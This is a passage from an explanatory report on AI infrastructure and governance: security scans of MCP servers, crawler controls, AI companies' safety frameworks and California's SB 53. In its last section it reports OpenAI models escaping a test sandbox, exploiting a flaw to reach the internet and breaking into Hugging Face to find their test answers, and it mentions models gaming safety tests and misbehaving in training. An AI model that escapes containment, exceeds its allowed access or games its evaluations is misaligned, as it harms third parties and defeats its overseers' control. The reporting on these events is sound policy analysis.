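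Downloads have grown quickly too. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download the same package each time they build or test a program. Still, the downloads and the traffic figures together leave little doubt that developers have moved well beyond experiments.

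### Why the connections spread so quickly

Before MCP, a developer who wanted to connect an AI application to a new data source generally had to write a connector for that pair. Five applications and twenty services could need 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 25 programs. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave this duplicated work as the reason for creating the standard.

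The first adopters of MCP did not have to wait for the whole industry, because one server and one AI application were enough to make it useful. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe Ben Schoepke, who wanted to make music by voice while looking after a baby and built an MCP server for the music program Ableton Live. As more servers and AI applications adopt the protocol, the applications have more to connect to and the servers have more potential users.

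Running a server has also become cheaper. Under earlier versions, some servers had to keep a record of a client's previous requests, so a company with several machines had to send each client to the same one every time or share the client's history among them. Since the July 2026 revision, every request carries what the server needs to process it, so a company can spread requests across its machines with ordinary web equipment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

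A2A offers less to a company that controls all its own agents. Eon has about twenty specialist agents that run inside one program and call one another directly. It used A2A when three agents had to run separately, including agents that customers might build themselves. Schifter would choose it again, mainly because customers can add an agent without waiting for Eon to write code. A basic connection took an afternoon, but making it reliable took about 400 more lines of code. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation reported more than 150 supporting organisations in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, but, as with content credentials, a list of supporters is little evidence of use.

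### What MCP requires and what it recommends

For remote servers that need a login, MCP specifies OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The user logs in to the service and approves certain permissions. The service then issues a token, a temporary pass that the program sends with each request. An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't meant for it. Otherwise, a malicious service could take a token that a user had given it and try it on another server.

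But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole mechanism optional. The strict rules apply only to those who choose to use it.

| Part | What the specification requires | What it only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | Servers with tools must answer `tools/list` | List them in a consistent order |
| Authorization | Nothing, unless the server supports it; then it must check every token | Remote servers that support authorization should follow the OAuth rules |
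| Permissions | Servers must have "proper access controls" | Clients should ask for no more access than they need |
| Human approval | Nothing | A person should be able to refuse any tool call |
| Identity of the client | Nothing | Clients should name themselves in each request |
| Audit records | Nothing | Clients should log which tools they use |

Some of this freedom is sensible, because a public weather service may not need a login and a local server can get its credentials from the user's computer. A server can also control access with a fixed key, as many do, and comply with the rule on permissions without OAuth. A server that lacks OAuth therefore doesn't necessarily break the specification.

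Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that clients send their own name with each request. This would do little to establish identity even if every client complied, because an attacker can send any name.

MCP began to spread before it had security rules, as the web did before HTTPS. The first version did not require authentication for remote servers. OAuth was added in March 2025, and Zhou and colleagues count further changes that June and November. The July 2026 revision discouraged a client registration method that many servers had already implemented, so developers who followed the 2025 rules have more work to do.

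### What the scans found

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used fixed keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 servers tested, which looks much worse than the result from Zhou and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Padilla's figure includes servers protected by a fixed key. Counted the same way, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be about 70%. Padilla also tested how the tools behaved, which is easier on servers that anyone can access, so the sample probably overrepresents open servers.

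Zhou and colleagues inspected some open servers at random and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Padilla found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without any access controls, and 68 security flaws serious enough to report.

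Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself with a server it has not used before. This saves developers from registering every application by hand, but it also lets an attacker register one. The attacker might then send a victim a login link that delivers the access code to the attacker's website.

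The 119 servers were not a random sample. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, kept those that supported dynamic registration, and had to exclude 316 with strict corporate access controls, which may well be among the safest. The finding is strong evidence that OAuth is hard to set up correctly for MCP, but it doesn't show that every MCP server with OAuth is insecure.

Authentication benefits a server's owner somewhat, which may be why about 59% of the live servers had some form of it. But much of the harm from a weak login falls on people who never chose the server, such as the customers in the exposed database. Developers notice the drawbacks of authentication sooner than that harm, since each login screen takes time to build and can put off new users. Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 also connected to another company's service, so one weak login could expose an account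 there.

### Who is asking, and where the answer came from

Even a secure connection may not identify the person an agent is acting for. At Eon, the right answer to a question about "active customers" depends on the team and region of the person asking. A2A has no standard field for that person's identity, so Eon's developers put it inside an identifier meant for tracking a conversation. This works because they control both ends of the connection, but another company's agent would not look for it there. A2A's stable version lets agents sign their cards, which helps a caller identify the agent it is calling but does not identify the person behind the request.

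A2A also lacks a standard way to show where an answer came from. Schifter gives the example "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". The reader can't tell which tables the agent searched, how recent they were or what counted as success. Eon therefore built an extension that sends the database query, the sources and their age along with the text. A receiving agent that can't read this record drops it and shows the answer anyway. The service keeps running, but the user may not learn that anything is missing, just as readers don't learn that a website has removed a photograph's credentials.

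Missing information can also lead to false answers. When one of Eon's remote agents failed, the error message sometimes did not reach the main agent's language model. The model then answered from the information it already had, as if nothing had gone wrong. The developers now turn every error into text that the model can read.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on some of these gaps. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity, and produces voluntary guidelines. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a practical demonstration that would apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's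 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

In a later post, NIST described many of the difficulties with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". It followed the post in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). If the problems are old, NIST can save developers time by showing how to combine existing standards. OAuth's poor record on MCP servers suggests that developers need this help.

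However, the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project's first stage does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. These agents are one of the hardest cases because a public server cannot issue or withdraw their identities, as a company can for its own agents. Neither NIST nor anyone else yet requires an unknown agent to prove whom it works for when it sends a request to such a server.

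### Asking crawlers and blocking them

Website owners have dealt with unknown automated visitors for much longer. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for example for a search engine or to collect AI training data. Since 1994, owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The file takes little effort to publish, but it works only if crawlers read and obey it. The IETF's 2022 standard for robots.txt states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

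In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues measured how well crawlers comply with robots.txt. They varied the rules on their own institution's websites and used 40 days of visitor logs to study 130 crawlers that identified themselves. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Rates at one institution may not hold across the web, but one would expect this pattern when crawlers lose data by obeying and face no penalty for ignoring the file.

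An owner may also want search engines to list a page but not want AI companies to train on it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on standard terms for expressing these preferences. They are even harder to police than robots.txt, because an owner can see in server logs when a crawler fetches a forbidden page, but only the AI company knows whether it later used the page for training.

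Websites have more control over crawlers that sign their requests. Normally a crawler identifies itself only by a name that anyone can copy. Cloudflare has promoted a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which engineers have taken to the IETF. Under it, a crawler signs its requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Cloudflare can check the signature and block crawlers the site's owner does not want before they reach the site. In July 2025 the company also began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

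A network operator can't reject every unsigned visitor, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A crawler can therefore leave out the signature and pretend to be a person. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way, which Perplexity disputed. Signing is most useful for crawlers whose owners want sites to recognise them, and the network operator has to identify the others by their behaviour. The arrangement also gives Cloudflare a say in which new search engines and research projects can read much of the web.

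### Who could enforce the rest

| Condition | Connecting agents | Authorization | Identity and audit records | robots.txt and AI preferences | Signed crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and automated | Yes for MCP, less so for A2A | Only partly, since OAuth is easy to get wrong | No, companies build their own | Yes for websites | Fairly, for crawlers with technical staff |
| Early gain | Yes | Some, for servers with private data | Little outside one organisation | Only from crawlers that obey | Yes, where sites admit recognised crawlers |
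| No silent undoing | Mostly | No, users cannot see a missing check | No, an agent can drop the record | No, a crawler can ignore it | Partly, since a crawler can pose as a person |
| Penalty from a powerful relying party | None needed so far | None for public servers as a whole | None | None from the signal itself | Yes, network operators can block |
| Penalty tied to the outcome | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | For access to pages, but not for their later use |

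The makers of popular AI applications are the most likely gatekeepers for MCP. They choose which servers appear in their directories and could warn users about the rest. But they have reasons to be lenient, because excluding a server makes their own product less useful and a competitor might accept it. A blanket rule against servers without a login would remove about two in five of the servers that respond, according to figures from Zhou and colleagues, including harmless public services.

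A narrower rule could apply only to tools that reach private data or change something. Checking that a server offers OAuth would not be enough, since all 119 servers with flaws would have passed. The application's maker could instead send the server a token meant for a different server and check that it refuses the token. Zhou and colleagues automated part of such testing, so it need not be very expensive. The maker would have to repeat the test, though, because a server can change its tools after an application has approved them.

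## AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework sets out which capabilities in a model trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. The company writes these rules itself and tests its own models against them. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, and at least one of them, Anthropic, which published the first, has built new safeguards to comply with its own. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

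### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before anyone has prepared for them. The threshold is met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation.

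Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9).

No single test can settle whether this has happened, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the example above, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already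 crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

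At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for intruders and for misbehaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, check its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and have internal testers who can beat its safeguards more often than the outsiders it pays to test them. At least one outside expert is to review its reports on these measures.

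If one of these measures is late, Anthropic describes the gap in its risk reports and may choose to pause, but nothing halts automatically. The policy also lists recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold, such as protecting models from theft by even the most capable states. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### From one company to twelve

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

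The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a published framework, including Meta, Cohere, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. So about 60% of the signatories had kept their promise to publish, but some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

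Publishing safety frameworks has since become partly a legal duty, and companies have begun to separate what the law requires from what they do voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new rules in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond those rules.

### Specific, tested and acted on at a cost

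A company can publish a framework that requires little of it, just as a domain owner can publish a DMARC record in monitoring mode, which doesn't ask receivers to block mail that fails authentication. A better measure of adoption than publication is whether the framework is specific, whether the company runs the tests, and whether it acts on the results when doing so hurts its business.

Many of the frameworks' most important passages are vague. OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework barely describes the tests. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely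 undefined. METR found that the frameworks share an outline of evaluations, security, deployment safeguards and accountability, but companies that follow it can still set very different thresholds.

Companies run the tests, though not always as promised. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of testing three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The lapses were small, and the public knows of them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

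Unclear test results have been a bigger problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such trials finish.

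Outside reviewers have gained more access, on terms the companies set. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR later studied in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and states METR's main conclusions freely, but readers can't check the reasoning behind them.

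The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded leading companies twice in 2025 in its *AI Safety Index* and gave none more than a C+ overall. The grades cover much more than safety frameworks. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

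The clearest case of a framework changing a product came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. They include filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic sometimes applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that a model had crossed the threshold for them. Anthropic says the framework pushed it to develop the filters.

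Even so, ASL-3 was not a severe test, since Anthropic says it could implement the safeguards "at reasonable costs". The company also narrowed the security standard that same month, just as it began to apply. The standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

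Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August because GPT-6 Astra had received a Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework. If true, this would be the strongest example of a framework stopping work, but Cotra's account supports only the slowdown.

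In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

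These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes make substantial sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence that its framework binds it, because Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, not as required by the policy. The framework's goals have had some effect, however. In October, Anthropic reported that its automated testing had matched or beaten its paid outside testers at getting past its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of the target date in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had met it.

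### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and notes that the same revision made it voluntary to test for the ability to spread disinformation.

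Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of its own measures may also depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic promises, in an appendix to its current policy, to follow its stricter industry recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

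Such clauses make economic sense. A company that holds back a model loses less business if its rivals do the same, just as a mail service that rejects unsigned messages loses less genuine mail once most senders sign. But conditional promises alone cannot get companies to start holding models back. Suppose two companies each promise to delay a dangerous model if the other does. Both can keep that promise without either delaying.

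Each company also needs to know what its rivals are doing. Anyone can read a published DMARC record, but an AI company's training plans are secret, and evidence about them may be commercially valuable. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" could help. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but its own openness gives it no assurance about its rivals.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

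Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it did not depend on anyone else's actions. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the safety levels required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development. The 24 February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed this commitment.

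| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexibility; tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause; regular risk reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
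| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since a report by the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

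Anthropic could also have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Admitting that it might not keep a promise was more honest than keeping it in name only. The new version of the policy requires far more detailed reports than the old one, so the change did not mean giving up on safeguards.

Many outsiders still saw this as a broken commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes people who now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. They ask why any other company would keep such a promise if the one best known for caution would not. Anthropic could also have made its argument about competitors in 2023, when it already had several. By its own account, what had changed was that the government action it had hoped for had not come.

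The criticism grew sharper before Anthropic went public in November. In a statement, the Future of Life Institute called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, who included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

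Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He favours slowing development instead and proposes laws that would apply to every leading developer. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

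Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company pushes its rivals to compete on building more powerful AI as well as on being careful. The added caution does not justify the added competition if even the best practices in the industry are still inadequate. There is evidence for both views. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks soon after Anthropic did, but Anthropic gave competition as the reason for weakening its own.

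Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise, because the company removed it before having to pause. Nine months after declining to promise a unilateral pause, the company delayed training for six weeks on its own. This suggests that acting alone was more practical than the February argument implied, but it does not refute that argument, because six weeks is much shorter than an indefinite pause.

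### How a framework differs from a technical standard

One AI company's safety framework does nothing to make another company's product work, whereas HTTPS works only if both the website and the browser support it. The early gains from a framework are in reputation and recruitment. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies soon take more interest. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

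Much of the benefit of AI safety frameworks goes to people who are neither customers nor employees of the companies that adopt them, and it depends on the least careful developer. An encrypted site protects its visitors even if other sites are unencrypted. But somebody who wants help with a weapon can try several models, so if nineteen companies block such requests and a twentieth with an equally capable model does not, much of the protection is lost.

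A company that writes its own framework can also change it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Some revision is unavoidable, because nobody knew in 2023 what models would be able to do. Engineers revise technical standards too, but a website with an expired certificate cannot change the rules for certificates.

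The largest difference is that a browser can verify a signature in a fraction of a second and refuse the connection if it fails, while no comparable check exists for the claim that a model will not undermine human control. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Training may also have taught models to do well on existing safety tests without making them safer.

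The dispute over the AI research threshold shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Four days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, Cotra (2026) concluded from the policy and METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had probably already crossed it. Anthropic, METR's researchers and Cotra had to interpret a trend, whereas two browsers given the same certificate will almost always both accept it or both reject it.

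### Who could turn an unsafe model away?

No relying party can reject a model automatically, but several groups could refuse to deal with a company that breaks its framework.

| Possible enforcer | What it could withhold | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Purchases | They want capable, reliable models and would bear little of the cost of a catastrophe |
| Insurers | Cover, or cover at a normal price | They have no record of past catastrophes to price from |
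| Investors | Money and votes | Faster AI research is part of what they are paying for |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | They earn money from the same companies, and some build competing models |
| Government buyers | Contracts | They may want fewer restrictions, not more |

Customers may even punish companies for being cautious. According to Voss, when OpenAI paused its training run, some businesses lost access mid-task without warning. A buyer with a deadline will probably remember the interruption longer than the reason for it. Insurers could be more useful for ordinary losses, such as damage from a faulty AI agent, than for the catastrophes that frameworks mainly address.

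Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold, information that the framework did not provide. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors risks lawsuits, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a voluntary report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

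But a warning to investors mainly protects the company if something goes wrong, and does not require it to reduce the risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The founders will largely keep control through a special share and, together with employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A worried shareholder could sell, but would struggle to change the policy.

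Cloud providers could stop a training run most directly, because no leading developer can train a model without enormous computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A supplier that enforced someone else's safety policy would give up some of that money, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft would also face suspicion of using safety to hold back a competitor.

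A large government buyer has more freedom to set conditions, but it can also use its power against a company's restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its technology in autonomous weapons. Voss reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the blacklisting was unlawful. The dispute concerned terms of use, not a capability threshold, but it shows that a powerful customer may want a safeguard removed.

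Any of these groups would also need an evaluator they trust to tell them which companies comply. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Evaluators from a different background might satisfy those critics, but few people outside the companies and the existing safety organisations have the necessary expertise.

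The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helps its members share information about threats. It resembles a standards committee in that it does not grade its members or approve their models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Three direct competitors acting together could reduce the fear of moving first, as World IPv6 Launch did for internet companies. But smaller rivals may see the body as an attempt to write rules that suit the leaders. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) already notes such pushback against the large companies' proposals for regulation. The new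 body could provide some enforcement by publishing a list of companies that meet its standards, much as C2PA lists approved cameras, but a company missing from the list could still train and sell its models.

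## Laws and official standards for frontier AI

Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, California can fine a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework. The law covers frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. Such laws can require a company to publish a framework, to follow it, or to include particular safeguards. If a company only has to publish a framework, it can choose undemanding rules. Similarly, large email senders can satisfy Google with a DMARC policy of `p=none`, while US federal agencies had to reach `p=reject`.

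### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

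SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law lets the developer decide what each approach should be. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not specify how often it should use them or what they should test.

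SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes it stronger than a rule that requires only publication, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies each train a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Company A's framework promises to withhold such a model until its filters pass an outside test, but the company releases it before then. Company B's framework promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", and the company releases its model without any after considering them. Company A has broken the law, but Company B probably has not, even though its model is at least as dangerous.

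A company may also weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Company A could have deleted its promise of an outside test before releasing the model, and the public might have learned of the change only afterwards.

Companies can also put stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, as OpenAI has done since May 2026. SB 53 might not require a company to keep those promises, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

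An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for every model with that rating, or only for those that could work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

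### Who can check

SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. Developers must publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

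Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework, or that make a forbidden false statement. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, narrowed the incidents that companies must report and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. But the auditors would have assessed only whether a company substantially complied with its own protocol, so Company B might have passed.

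### An attack that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the answers to their test might be stored there. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself.

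Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Companies must report four kinds of incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

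The law's exclusion covers tests meant to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A company might therefore have to report a similar escape if its models had clearly deceived it. But a dangerous near miss can go unreported, even though reporting it could help other companies prevent a worse incident. When companies do have to report an incident, they report it to the state and not to the public, whereas California requires them to disclose when hackers steal people's data.

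California then turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

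Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and gave investigators little that wasn't already public. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

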